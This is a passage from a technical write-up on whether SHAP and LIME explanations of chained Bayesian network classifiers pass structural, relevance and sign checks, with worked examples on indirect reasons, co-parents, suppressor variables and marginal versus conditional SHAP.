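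Reviews of explanation evaluation treat completeness as separate from correctness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a correct explanation as "nothing but the truth" and a complete one as "the whole truth". *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that is partially correct but incomplete because it highlights only one of several relevant features. By these definitions, all three checks concern correctness, and an explanation can pass them no matter how incomplete it is.

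A sensible completeness rule would require the explanation to include every pair in SD that is relevant in the case at hand. In the all-+ case, these are (h, c), (n, c), (s, e) and (c, e). Simply reversing the inclusion, so that the explanation must contain every pair in SD, would also require (d, c). That pair fails the relevance check, so no explanation could satisfy both requirements.

Albini and colleagues do not adopt such a rule, partly because an explanation may leave out a feature that is merely less important than others. They contrast their relevance check, which places a condition only on the features that an explanation includes, with an axiom called sensitivity, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for neural networks in 2017. Part of the axiom applies when an input and a baseline (a reference input) differ in one feature and the network's predictions for them differ. That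 feature must then receive a nonzero score, so the explanation has to include it.

A stricter comparison of graphs would also catch missing links. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* defines an explanation as faithful to a model's graph if it recovers the correct conditional independence structure, up to Markov equivalence. Markov equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables, so a missing link counts as an error, just as an invented one does. The paper acknowledges that this requirement is rather strict and uses weaker conditions instead.

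### Sizes

The checks also count every reason equally, whatever the size of its score. In SHAP's explanation of e = +, the score of n is almost ten times that of d. Three of the four reasons (75%) fail the structural check, but they make up 63% of the total absolute score. The difference is larger for the relevance check, where the two failing reasons, d and h, are half of the reasons but only 15% of the total. The percentage of failing reasons can therefore make an explanation look worse than it is if most of the failures have scores close to zero.

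Ignoring small scores would not make the explanation of e = + pass the structural check. The time-series paper points out that any such threshold implies a graph in which a feature is connected to the prediction if its score exceeds the threshold. Albini and colleagues' conversion of scores into pairs is equivalent to a threshold of zero on the absolute score. A threshold of 0.1 would remove d and h, and the two remaining reasons would pass the relevance and sign checks, but the explanation would still fail the structural check because of (n, e). Feature n has the largest score of the four, so any threshold that removed it would also remove s and leave the explanation empty.

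## Reasons between variables that are not directly connected

The structural check rejects the reason (n, e), from the news cycle to the external event, because the finance chain has no direct link from n to e. Yet changing n alone reverses the prediction for e, so "n is a reason for e" is not simply false. The sense in which such a statement can be true depends on how the two variables are related, and the finance chain and the invented infection network together contain four different cases.

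| Reason (V, W) | Link from V to W | Path from V to W | Changing V alone alters P(W) | V and W associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n, e) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (d, e) | no | yes | no | yes |
| (vaccination, infection) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (crowded housing, infection) | no | no | no | yes |

Both n and d are linked to c, and c is linked to e, but neither (n, e) nor (d, e) is in the structural description. The fourth column uses the all-+ case for the finance chain and, for infection, an exposed patient with a fever and no recent vaccination. Two variables are associated if learning one changes the probability of the other when nothing else is known. For the finance chain, this assumes all sixteen inputs are equally likely.

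No two columns contain the same answers, so the question "Is V a reason for W?" has four possible meanings.

### Direct and indirect reasons

A direct reason is a pair that belongs to the structural description. In an indirect reason, the two variables are linked only through other variables, as n is linked to e through c. The structural check accepts only direct reasons. A looser rule would accept (V, W) whenever a path of links in the structural description leads from V to W.

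In the finance chain, the path-based rule adds (d, e), (h, e) and (n, e) to the five direct links, so all four of SHAP's reasons for e pass. Every feature has a path to e, so any flat explanation of e would pass. The rule still excludes some reasons, such as (s, c). In the "play outside" chain with three features, it adds only (p, o), which links pressure to o through rain, and excludes (w, r). With a single class, the two rules allow the same reasons, since any path from a feature to the class is one link long.

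The best argument for accepting (n, e) is that e would have been different without n. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive, meaning that A causes C whenever A causes B and B causes C. But *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that even those who deny this in general have not questioned it for simple chains in which the last event depends on the first, as is the case for (n, e). This reason is also useful to whoever supplies the input, because they enter s, d, h and n but never c.

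The path-based rule also accepts (d, e) and (h, e), although changing d or h alone has no effect on e in the all-+ case. One can defend this with a distinction that *Causes and Explanations* attributes to Hall, between dependence, where the event would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps to bring the event about. Hall takes production to be transitive, but not dependence. The classifier used d to compute c and c to compute e, so d helped to produce the prediction even though it made no difference to it. The strict rule relies on a similar idea when it accepts (d, c), since changing d makes no difference to c either, so any objection to accepting such variables applies to both rules.

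The better argument for the strict rule is that indirect reasons leave out something a user may need. Suppose an analyst knows that consumer confidence has not dropped, and corrects c from + to −. The probability of e = + falls to 0, and the news cycle no longer affects the prediction, because the second classifier receives only s and c. A user who has the pairs (n, c) and (c, e) can work this out, but one who has only (n, e) may go on treating the bad news as a reason to expect the event.

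The strict rule also keeps separate influences apart. In the "play outside" chain, temperature affects the decision to play both directly and through the prediction of rain, and a flat explanation merges the two into one score. The path-based rule also treats a path of five links like a single link, although causation may weaken along a chain. *Graded Causation and Defaults* supports this view with an example in which the event nearest to the outcome needs fewer unusual conditions to bring the outcome about than the most distant event does.

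The path-based rule is too weak on its own, and it adds nothing when combined with the relevance check, which requires that changing V alone alters the probability of W. Any indirect reason that passes the relevance check also satisfies the path-based rule, so requiring both is the same as requiring the relevance check alone.

In their 2020 paper on counterfactual explanations, Albini and colleagues proposed a compromise. They include a variable in the explanation of a class if a path of relevant links leads from it to that class, but they show only the individual links. The news cycle would appear in an explanation of e, connected to it through c. This seems to give the user everything that (n, e) would, as long as the user can tell from the separate links whether n matters to e.

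### When links do not compose

In the all-+ case, h opposes c = +, because changing h to − raises the probability of c = + from 0.60 to 1. c = + supports e = +, because changing c to − lowers the probability of e = + from 0.60 to 0. Both reasons pass all three checks. Changing h leaves the probability of e = + at 0.60, even though a reader would naturally conclude from these two reasons that h opposes e = +.

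The inference fails because the first classifier passes on only the predicted value of c. If it passed on the probability instead, the probability of e = + with s = + would be 0.60 × P(c = +). The table compares the two arrangements.

| Change to the all-+ case | P(c = +) | P(e = +) if the chain passes the value | P(e = +) if the chain passes the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
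| n to − | 0.35 | 0 | 0.21 |
| h to − | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| d to − | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

When the chain passes the value, a change affects e only if it moves the probability of c = + across one half. This is why n has a decisive effect on e and h has none, even though h has the larger effect on c. When the chain passes the probability, changing h raises the probability of e = + from 0.36 to 0.60, so h = + does oppose e = +, as the two links suggest.

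With a two-valued intermediate variable and probabilities passed on, the effects multiply:

change in P(e = +) = change in P(c = +) × (P(e = +) when c = + minus P(e = +) when c = −).

The signs of the influences along a chain therefore multiply too. *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) describes networks that record only these signs and combine them this way. When parallel chains join the same two variables, the networks add the chains' signs, and the overall sign can be ambiguous if one chain's influence is positive and another's is negative.

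An intermediate variable with three values can break the pattern even if the chain passes on probabilities. Suppose the probability of y = + is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 when m is 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that these values of m have probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and that changing a feature x turns them into 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The actual value of x supports m = 1, and m = 1 supports y = + more than either alternative does. But changing x raises the probability of y = + from 0.58 to 0.84, because it moves 0.4 of the probability from m = 3 to m = 2 and only 0.2 from m = 1 to m = 2.

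#### Critical influences

Albini and colleagues' 2020 paper gives conditions under which links do compose, using predicted values rather than probabilities. A link from V to W is a critical influence in a given case if at least one change to V is possible and every such change, with W's other inputs held fixed, changes the predicted value of W.

Their third theorem concerns a variable V with exactly one path to W. If every link on that path is a critical influence, then any change to V changes the predicted value of W, provided the other inputs to the variables along the path stay the same. The proof shows that a change to V changes the next variable's value, which changes the value after that, and so on until W.

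The theorem holds because, in a critical influence, changing one variable's value changes another's, and that second change can then start the next link. In the relevance check, a changed value only has to change a probability, which may not be enough to change the value that a later classifier receives.

In the finance chain, (n, c) and (c, e) are both critical in the all-+ case, and there is only one path from n to e. The theorem therefore correctly implies that changing n reverses the prediction for e. It does not apply to h, because (h, c) is not critical. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, has a similar result. Under its own definition, causation is transitive if the first cause is connected to the final effect only through the intermediate variable.

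#### Two routes

Links can also fail to compose when one variable affects another by two routes. Let c₁ and c₂ both be copies of a feature x, and let y be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Changing x changes c₁, and changing only the c₁ input to the last classifier changes y from 0 to 1. The same holds for c₂, so all four links pass the relevance check. But changing x changes both copies, so y stays at 0.

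The pair (x, y) is a more serious problem for the path-based rule than (d, e). The rule accepts (x, y) even though x never affects y, whereas the currency devaluation d affects e in some cases.

In this example, c₁ and c₂ never differ, so neither has a critical influence on y. Every link becomes critical if we add a second feature z and make c₂ the opposite of x when z = 1 and a copy of x when z = 0. But y then always equals z, so x still has no effect on it. The theorem does not apply because two paths lead from x to y.

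A feature can also change a prediction through two routes together, even when a change through either final link alone would not. The 2020 paper's version of the "play outside" classifier has four binary features: wind, temperature, humidity and pressure. On a windy, cold day with low humidity and low pressure, it predicts rain and staying in. It would still predict staying in if the day were warm but the rain prediction stayed the same, or if the day were cold but no rain were predicted. However, changing the temperature input to warm also changes the rain prediction to no rain, so the classifier predicts playing outside.

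In this case, the pair (temperature, play outside) passes the structural check because the classifier uses temperature directly to predict playing outside. It passes the relevance check because a change in temperature also changes the prediction of rain. Neither result shows that the direct link has an effect by itself.

Users therefore cannot always tell from a list of links, even an accurate one, which features matter to the final prediction. To find out whether a feature matters, one has to change it and run the whole chain. An explanation could include the result separately, for example by listing (n, c) and (c, e) as direct reasons and adding that n affects e through c.

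### Co-parents

The structural check accepts a co-parent of the class as a reason even if the two are independent when nothing else is known, as vaccination and infection are.

The problem is easier to see in a smaller network, where the class C and a feature X₂ are independent fair coins and both have an arc to a second feature, X₁. The probability of X₁ = 1 is 0.9 if C or X₂ is 1, and 0.1 otherwise.

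| X₁ | X₂ | P(C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If X₁ is unknown, the probability of C = 1 is 0.5 for either value of X₂. Once X₁ is known to be 1, changing X₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, because X₂ = 1 is enough to explain X₁ = 1. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the classifier predicts C = 1, and (X₂, C) passes all three checks as a positive reason.

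When X₁ and X₂ are both 0, the classifier predicts C = 0, and X₂ = 0 is again a positive reason. X₂ = 0 can therefore support either class, depending on X₁. X₁ is strong evidence about the class when X₂ = 0 and no evidence when X₂ = 1.

#### The case against co-parents as reasons

Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should not present such a feature as important. Their criterion, the statistical association property, requires that any feature with a nonzero importance score be associated with the target, the variable that the model predicts. X₂ is independent of the target C, so giving it a nonzero score would violate this criterion.

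In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence a model's decision from features associated with the target. They accept that suppressors influence the decision, but argue that only features associated with the target should count as important, because people may otherwise draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation. In one example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a diagnostic marker differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

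Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with numbers. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and has a prior probability of 15%. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes. With their noise level, a reading of 135 implies a probability of diabetes of about 98% if the intake was 40, but only about 7% if it was 80. Shapley values accordingly count a high intake as evidence against diabetes. That is correct as a description of the inference, but a reader could take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

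Haufe and colleagues also doubt whether a model "uses" a suppressor in the ordinary sense. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give an example with two features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The first is x₁ = z + η, where z is the target and η is a disturbance unrelated to z, and the second is x₂ = η. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, but its output is statistically independent of x₂.

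This matters if x₂ is a protected attribute in a hiring model. An auditor who sees the weight may suspect discrimination and have x₂ removed. The remaining feature, x₁, still contains η, so the removal would make predictions vary with the attribute when they previously did not.

#### The case for accepting them

The classifier cannot compute its probability without the co-parent X₂, because it needs X₂ to look up P(X₁ | C, X₂). If (V, W) is a reason whenever V's value helped to determine W's, then (X₂, C) is a reason.

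Research on feature selection also supports keeping co-parents. According to *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017), if every combination of values has a positive probability, the Markov boundary is exactly the set of strongly relevant features, which provide information about the target that no combination of the others provides. In the lung cancer network in *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023), the boundary includes smoking, coughing and allergy, which is a co-parent.

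*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) defines important features as those whose absence makes the model perform worse. Whether X₂ is important by this definition depends on the measure of performance. The best classifier that uses only X₁ is right 70% of the time, and adding X₂ doesn't change that. But adding X₂ does make the classifier's probabilities more accurate, lowering their mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.17.

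The association criterion also has trouble with features that are informative only together. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coins, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Neither feature is associated with Y, although the two together determine it. By the association criterion, no feature may count as important for a classifier that is always right. Martin and Haufe accept the general point that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (Their own example, in which Y is the product of two fair coins, does not show this, because each coin is associated with the product.)

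The same example shows that the dispute is partly about the world outside the classifier. Tossing coins for Y and X₂ and setting X₁ to 1 if they differ generates the same distribution. In this version X₂ is a co-parent of Y, whereas in the original it was a parent. The classifier's predictions and structural description are the same in both versions.

Martin and Haufe's modified Shapley values distinguish the two versions. The method computes a feature's contribution with the other features set by intervention instead of observed. If X₁ is an effect of Y, setting it by intervention cuts its connection to Y, so X₂ gets a score of zero, but if X₁ and X₂ are both causes of Y, X₂ keeps a nonzero score. The method therefore needs a causal graph, which a Bayesian network classifier does not necessarily provide.

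A feature that is associated with the target can also have a Shapley score with an unintuitive sign. In a synthetic example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index is associated with diabetes. But once blood glucose is known, a high index can count against diabetes, because it accounts for part of the glucose reading. The index meets the association criterion, but its negative score could mislead a reader in the same way as the score for breakfast.

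The structural check is right to accept co-parents when the claim is about what the classifier computed. These pairs mislead people mostly because they omit the shared child. For example, "vaccination is a reason against infection" invites the wrong conclusion. It would be clearer to say "vaccination could also explain the fever, so the fever is weaker evidence of infection", but that statement involves three variables, so neither a chart of feature scores nor a set of ordered pairs can express it.

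Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, study networks in which every dependence implied by the graph is present in the distribution. They show that in these networks a parent or child of the target improves an accurate prediction whichever other variables are already known. A co-parent that is not also a parent or child adds nothing in at least one situation; for example, X₂ adds nothing when X₁ is unknown. An explanation could use this difference to mark such co-parents as features that matter only in combination with others.

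### Association without use

Crowded housing is associated with infection in the invented network because it makes exposure more likely. The reason (crowded housing, infection) still fails the structural and relevance checks, because housing does not affect the classifier's output once exposure is known.

The association criterion does not exclude this reason, because association is only a necessary condition for importance. "Crowded housing is a reason for the predicted infection" is false as an account of how the classifier reached this patient's prediction. It can still be true in the sense that someone who knew nothing else about the patient should take housing into account, and a health official deciding which districts to test first might want to know that.

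The difference can affect what people do. Albini and colleagues imagine a patient who is predicted to have a high risk of disease and given an explanation that mentions a raised value in a blood test. The patient tries to lower the value, then learns that doing so would not have changed the prediction. Even if the prediction was correct, the patient has less reason to trust the system. An explanation that mentions crowded housing could mislead a patient in the same way, since moving house would not change the prediction if the exposure entry stayed the same.

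Features that are not directly connected to the target do not necessarily get small scores. Ma and Tourani use Shapley values to measure how much each variable contributes to predictive performance across all cases. If one variable alone blocks every connection between a second variable and the target, whatever else is known, the first gets the higher score. By that argument, exposure scores higher than crowded housing, and fever scores higher than absence from work.

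A variable that is not directly connected to the target can score higher than those that are when several variables together are needed to block the connection. In one of Ma and Tourani's examples, a target T and another variable S are each the sum of the same three variables plus separate noise. Once the three are known, S adds nothing to the prediction of T. Yet S scores 0.26, compared with 0.16 for each of the three, because S alone predicts T better than any one of them does.

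In another example, T is usually 1 if its two parents, A and B, are equal and usually 0 if they differ. Predicting T from both parents is 90% accurate, but predicting it from either one alone is only 52.5% accurate, barely better than chance. A third variable, which influences both parents, predicts T with 82% accuracy on its own but adds nothing once the parents are known. Its score is 0.22, while A and B together get 0.18, so more than half of the credit goes to a variable outside the Markov boundary.

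These scores correctly measure how useful each variable is on average when some of the others are unknown. But if the classifier always receives A and B, the third variable is not a reason for any of its predictions. SHAP scores for individual predictions can also credit unused features, depending on how the method fills in unknown values.

An association can also exist in the network's distribution but not in the data, as with wind and rain in the three-feature "play outside" example. Someone who defends (w, r) as an association would therefore have to say whether it holds in the data or only in the network. Neither would make wind a reason for the chain's prediction of rain, because that prediction does not use wind.

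## Why LIME and SHAP fail the test

Three of SHAP's four reasons for the external event fail the structural check, for two different causes. The reason (n, e) fails because a feature attribution cannot include consumer confidence, the class that connects the news cycle to the event. The reasons from d and h appear in the explanation only because SHAP averages over inputs other than the one it explains. Two other causes of failure do not occur in this example. Conditional SHAP can credit features that the classifier does not use, and LIME's random sampling gives such features small scores by chance.

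### Attributions link only features to classes

A flat explanation cannot contain the link (c, e), however good its scores are. Suppose an ideal method scored each feature by how much the probability of e = + falls when that feature alone changes from + to −. The scores would be −0.40 for s, 0.60 for n, and 0 for d and h. The nonzero scores would leave two reasons, (s, e) and (n, e). Both pass the relevance and sign checks, but (n, e) fails the structural check.

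To pass the structural check for e, SHAP would have to give d, h and n scores of zero. But its scores must add up to the prediction minus the base value, 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03, so s would have to receive all of the 0.03. That would make s = + a positive reason for e = +, although changing s to − raises the probability from 0.60 to 1. So for this prediction, no flat attribution whose scores add up as SHAP's do can pass both the structural check and the sign check.

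The number of failures depends on the chain. In the "play outside" example with three features, a flat explanation of o has only one failing pair, (p, o). If the last class in a chain had only other classes as inputs, every reason in a flat explanation of it would fail. The first class in a chain is never affected because all its inputs are features.

Failures of this kind say little about the quality of the scores. In the case of n, the explanation gets only the route wrong.

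### Averaging over other inputs

The currency devaluation d has a SHAP score of 0.026 for e = +, although changing d leaves the probability of e = + at 0.60. The table shows how the Shapley formula produces this score. It lists the expected probability of e = + before and after d = + becomes known, with all sixteen inputs equally likely.

| Already known | Before d | After d | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
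| nothing | 0.566 | 0.644 | 0.078 | 1/4 |
| s | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.075 | 1/12 |
| h | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0 | 1/12 |
| n | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 1/12 |
| s, h | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 1/12 |
| s, n | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 1/12 |
| h, n | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 1/12 |
| s, h, n | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 1/4 |

Only the first two rows contribute:

0.078 × 1/4 + 0.075 × 1/12 = 0.026.

The first classifier predicts c = + whenever n = +, and also when d = + and h = −. The value of d therefore matters only when h and n are both −, which is true of four of the sixteen inputs. While h and n are unknown, SHAP includes those four inputs in its average, so d appears to help. Once h = + or n = + is known, the average excludes them and d adds nothing. In the case being explained, h and n are both +, so d's entire SHAP score comes from inputs that differ from this case in at least two features.

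The score also depends on which cases SHAP averages over. If only 10% of them had n = −, instead of half, the score of d would fall from 0.026 to 0.005, with no change to the classifier or the input. If none had n = −, the score would be zero and the reason (d, e) would disappear.

The positive score is arithmetically correct. SHAP is designed to explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction, and over all sixteen inputs e = + is more probable when d = +. The relevance and sign checks test whether d = + supported this particular prediction, and it is a mistake to take a positive score to mean that it did.

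#### LIME averages too

LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of the input, so it also draws on other cases. To see this without any sampling noise, suppose that LIME uses each of the sixteen inputs once, as a copy in which some features have changed from + to −, and that each changed feature halves the copy's weight. The fitted coefficient of d is then the weighted share of copies with h = − and n = −, multiplied by the average effect of c on e in the weighted copies:

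1/9 × 0.617 = 0.069.

LIME assigns s, h and n the same signs as SHAP does, so it gives the same four reasons and fails the same checks. A narrower focus would reduce the coefficient of d but leave it positive. If each changed feature cut the weight to a tenth, for example, the coefficient would fall to 0.005.

#### Relevant features can score zero

Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two binary features. It outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0. When both features are 1, changing feature 1 alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing feature 2 alone has no effect.

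SHAP's scores reverse this. Feature 1 adds 0.25 to the expected output if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. An explanation built from these scores would omit feature 1, the only relevant feature, and name feature 2, which is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, had already shown that an irrelevant feature can outrank relevant ones. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

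Létoffé and colleagues blame the function v, the expected prediction given the known features, and propose to base it instead on whether those features guarantee the prediction. A simple version of v is 1 for a set of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other set. In the finance chain, n = + guarantees the prediction e = +, and no set without n does. All the credit then goes to n, and d and h disappear from the explanation. The remaining reason, (n, e), still fails the structural check, because changing v does not change the explanation's format.

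### Conditional SHAP and ignored features

The features have been independent so far, so marginal and conditional SHAP have agreed. They differ in a network with arcs from C to A and from A to B, where C is the class. Let C be a fair coin, and let A and B each copy their parent's value with probability 0.9. The Markov boundary of C is A alone, so the structural description is {(A, C)}. When A and B are both 1, the classifier gives C = 1 a probability of 0.90, and changing B to 0 leaves that probability the same.

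| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. When B = 1 is known and A is not, marginal SHAP sets A to 1 half of the time regardless of B, so the expected probability stays at 0.50. Conditional SHAP accounts for A probably being 1 as well, and gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

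With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them. The marginal scores are

- B: ½ × (0.50 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0;
- A: ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The conditional scores are

- B: ½ × (0.82 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.16;
- A: ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.24.

Conditional SHAP thus produces the positive reason (B, C), which fails all three checks. The network has only one class, so the format did not cause this failure.

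If the conditional distribution comes from the network, the expected class probability given some known features is the class probability given those features, v(S) = P(c | x_S). So 0.82 is the probability the network would return if the value of A were missing. Conditional SHAP in effect runs the network on every incomplete version of the case and averages what each feature adds. B is informative in some of those versions, but the classifier received the complete case.

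A feature outside the boundary will therefore usually get a nonzero conditional score if it is connected to the class, as crowded housing and absence from work are in the infection network. Ma and Tourani prove that a feature with no path to the class adds nothing to predictive performance, whichever other features are known. Its independence from the class also makes its conditional score zero.

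#### Wrong signs for features that the model uses

Filling in features conditionally can also change the sign of a score. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for the model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The score of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If β₁ = 0, the model does not use x₁, but the feature's conditional score is ρβ₂x₁/2. Now let β₁ = −0.2, β₂ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The first feature lowers the output by 0.2 compared with its average value, so its marginal score is −0.2. Its conditional score is −0.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.28. The conditional score is positive because it combines x₁'s negative effect on the output with its correlation with x₂, which raises the output.

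#### Taking the minimum instead of the average

B scores 0.16 because it adds 0.32 in one order and nothing in the other, and SHAP averages the two. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, propose keeping the smallest contribution instead of the average. They score features by their contribution to predictive performance over all cases, not to single predictions. Their example is a chain from X₁ to X₂ to X₃ to a target Y, in which only X₃ is needed to predict Y. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so X₁ and X₂ get credit even though they are redundant. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

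The proof for this method assumes that the target does not influence any feature. Naive Bayes breaks that assumption because its arcs all run from the class to the features. The assumption matters most for co-parents, which belong to the boundary but add nothing while the shared child is unknown. Their minimum contribution is therefore zero, so the method would drop them even though the classifier needs them.

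### Which version of SHAP to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them by treating the features as independent, which in practice gives the marginal version of SHAP. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They warn against "improving" the software by estimating conditional expectations more accurately.

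Janzing and colleagues use the most extreme form of the network above, in which the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each a score of 0.25, although the model doesn't use x₂. They explain that this doesn't violate the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to v, the function defined on sets of known features. Conditional v changes when x₂ becomes known, so the rule doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a feature the model ignores.

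They argue for the marginal v by treating the classifier as a causal system whose inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world. To find an input's effect, one sets its value by hand and leaves the other inputs alone, so they keep their usual distribution. The expected output under that intervention is exactly the marginal v. For this purpose, it does not matter whether fever, for example, causes absence from work, because typing a different value for fever into the classifier does not change the entry for absence.

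Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the missing rule for the model itself. A feature is a dummy if changing its value never changes the output, whatever the other features are, and a method satisfies their Dummy axiom if it always gives dummies a score of zero. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients with ten features, and the fitting procedure set seven of the ten coefficients to zero. Conditional SHAP still gave those seven features nonzero scores. They warn that a fairness auditor could conclude from such scores that a model is sensitive to a feature it does not use.

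#### The case for the conditional version

The same behaviour can be an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers want a score to show that a feature matters through other features, while others consider that paradoxical. If a lender removes a protected attribute from a model but keeps proxies for it, marginal SHAP gives the attribute a score of zero, while conditional SHAP may reveal the connection.

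In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that whether attributions should reflect the model or the data depends on their purpose. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the features that were.

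They then compared the versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features near the top that hardly affected the model. For leukaemia data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave high ranks to relevant genes that the model had left out.

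The loan task resembles the relevance check, since both involve changing an input and running the model again. The gene task uses the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for most work in explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model.

Later authors have not settled the matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional scores, and quotes the defence that they reflect a model's dependence on the information a feature communicates "rather than its algebraic dependence". The documentation for the software package *shapr* (2025) warns that ignoring dependence gives misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not pursue the marginal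 one. Sarpong and Commey ask only that every paper name the version it computes.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise with a weaker Dummy axiom, which requires a zero score only if neither the model nor the data's probability density depends on the feature. In the network with A and B, the density depends on B, so this axiom would allow a nonzero score for B and would not guarantee that a method passes the structural check.

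#### Impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it can use cases that never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. The same objection applies to the relevance and sign checks.

This objection does not affect the score of an ignored feature. The classifier's output is the same for every value of B, even in impossible cases, so B scores zero. The objection does apply to features that the classifier uses, because their scores, and sometimes their signs, can depend on cases that no one will ever submit. Impossible inputs can therefore make an explanation fail the sign check, but they cannot add a feature from outside the boundary to it.

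A practical difficulty with conditional SHAP is that one normally has to estimate how the features depend on each other. A Bayesian network classifier already encodes these dependencies, so no separate estimate is needed. But a more accurate conditional distribution would not help with the structural check, since the score of 0.16 for B was computed from the exact one.

#### Causal versions

Rozenfeld also argues that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. If A causes B, revealing causes before effects gives A a score of 0.40 and B a score of 0. If B causes A, the same rule gives B 0.32 and A 0.08. The conditional scores, 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B, are the averages of these two results. On this view, conditional SHAP treats each feature as a cause of the other.

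The calculation is right, but the interpretation can be disputed. The average over both orders can equally well describe how much we learn from each feature when we do not know which we will learn first, and that reading involves no causal claim. It still does not support counting B as a reason, because the classifier receives both features at once.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in missing features, by drawing them from their distribution after an intervention on the known ones. B then scores 0.16 if B causes A, because setting B changes A, but zero if A causes B. Yet a network with arcs from B to A and from A to C can have the same distribution, predictions and structural description as the original. B's causal score would differ between the two networks even though the classifier's computation would be the same.

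*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises both standard versions of SHAP on causal grounds. If one feature influences another, marginal SHAP misses the part of the first feature's effect that passes through the second, while conditional SHAP credits the second with what it reveals about the first. Both criticisms are fair if the score is meant to describe the world. But a classifier that receives both features as given does not include the influence of one on the other, so omitting that influence is correct for the structural check.

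A reason is a claim that V's value helped to determine W's, and the marginal version of SHAP is the better choice for that claim. However, Haufe and colleagues list both versions of SHAP, along with LIME, among the methods that attribute importance to features unrelated to the target. The structural check accepts such features when they are co-parents.

### Sampling noise in LIME

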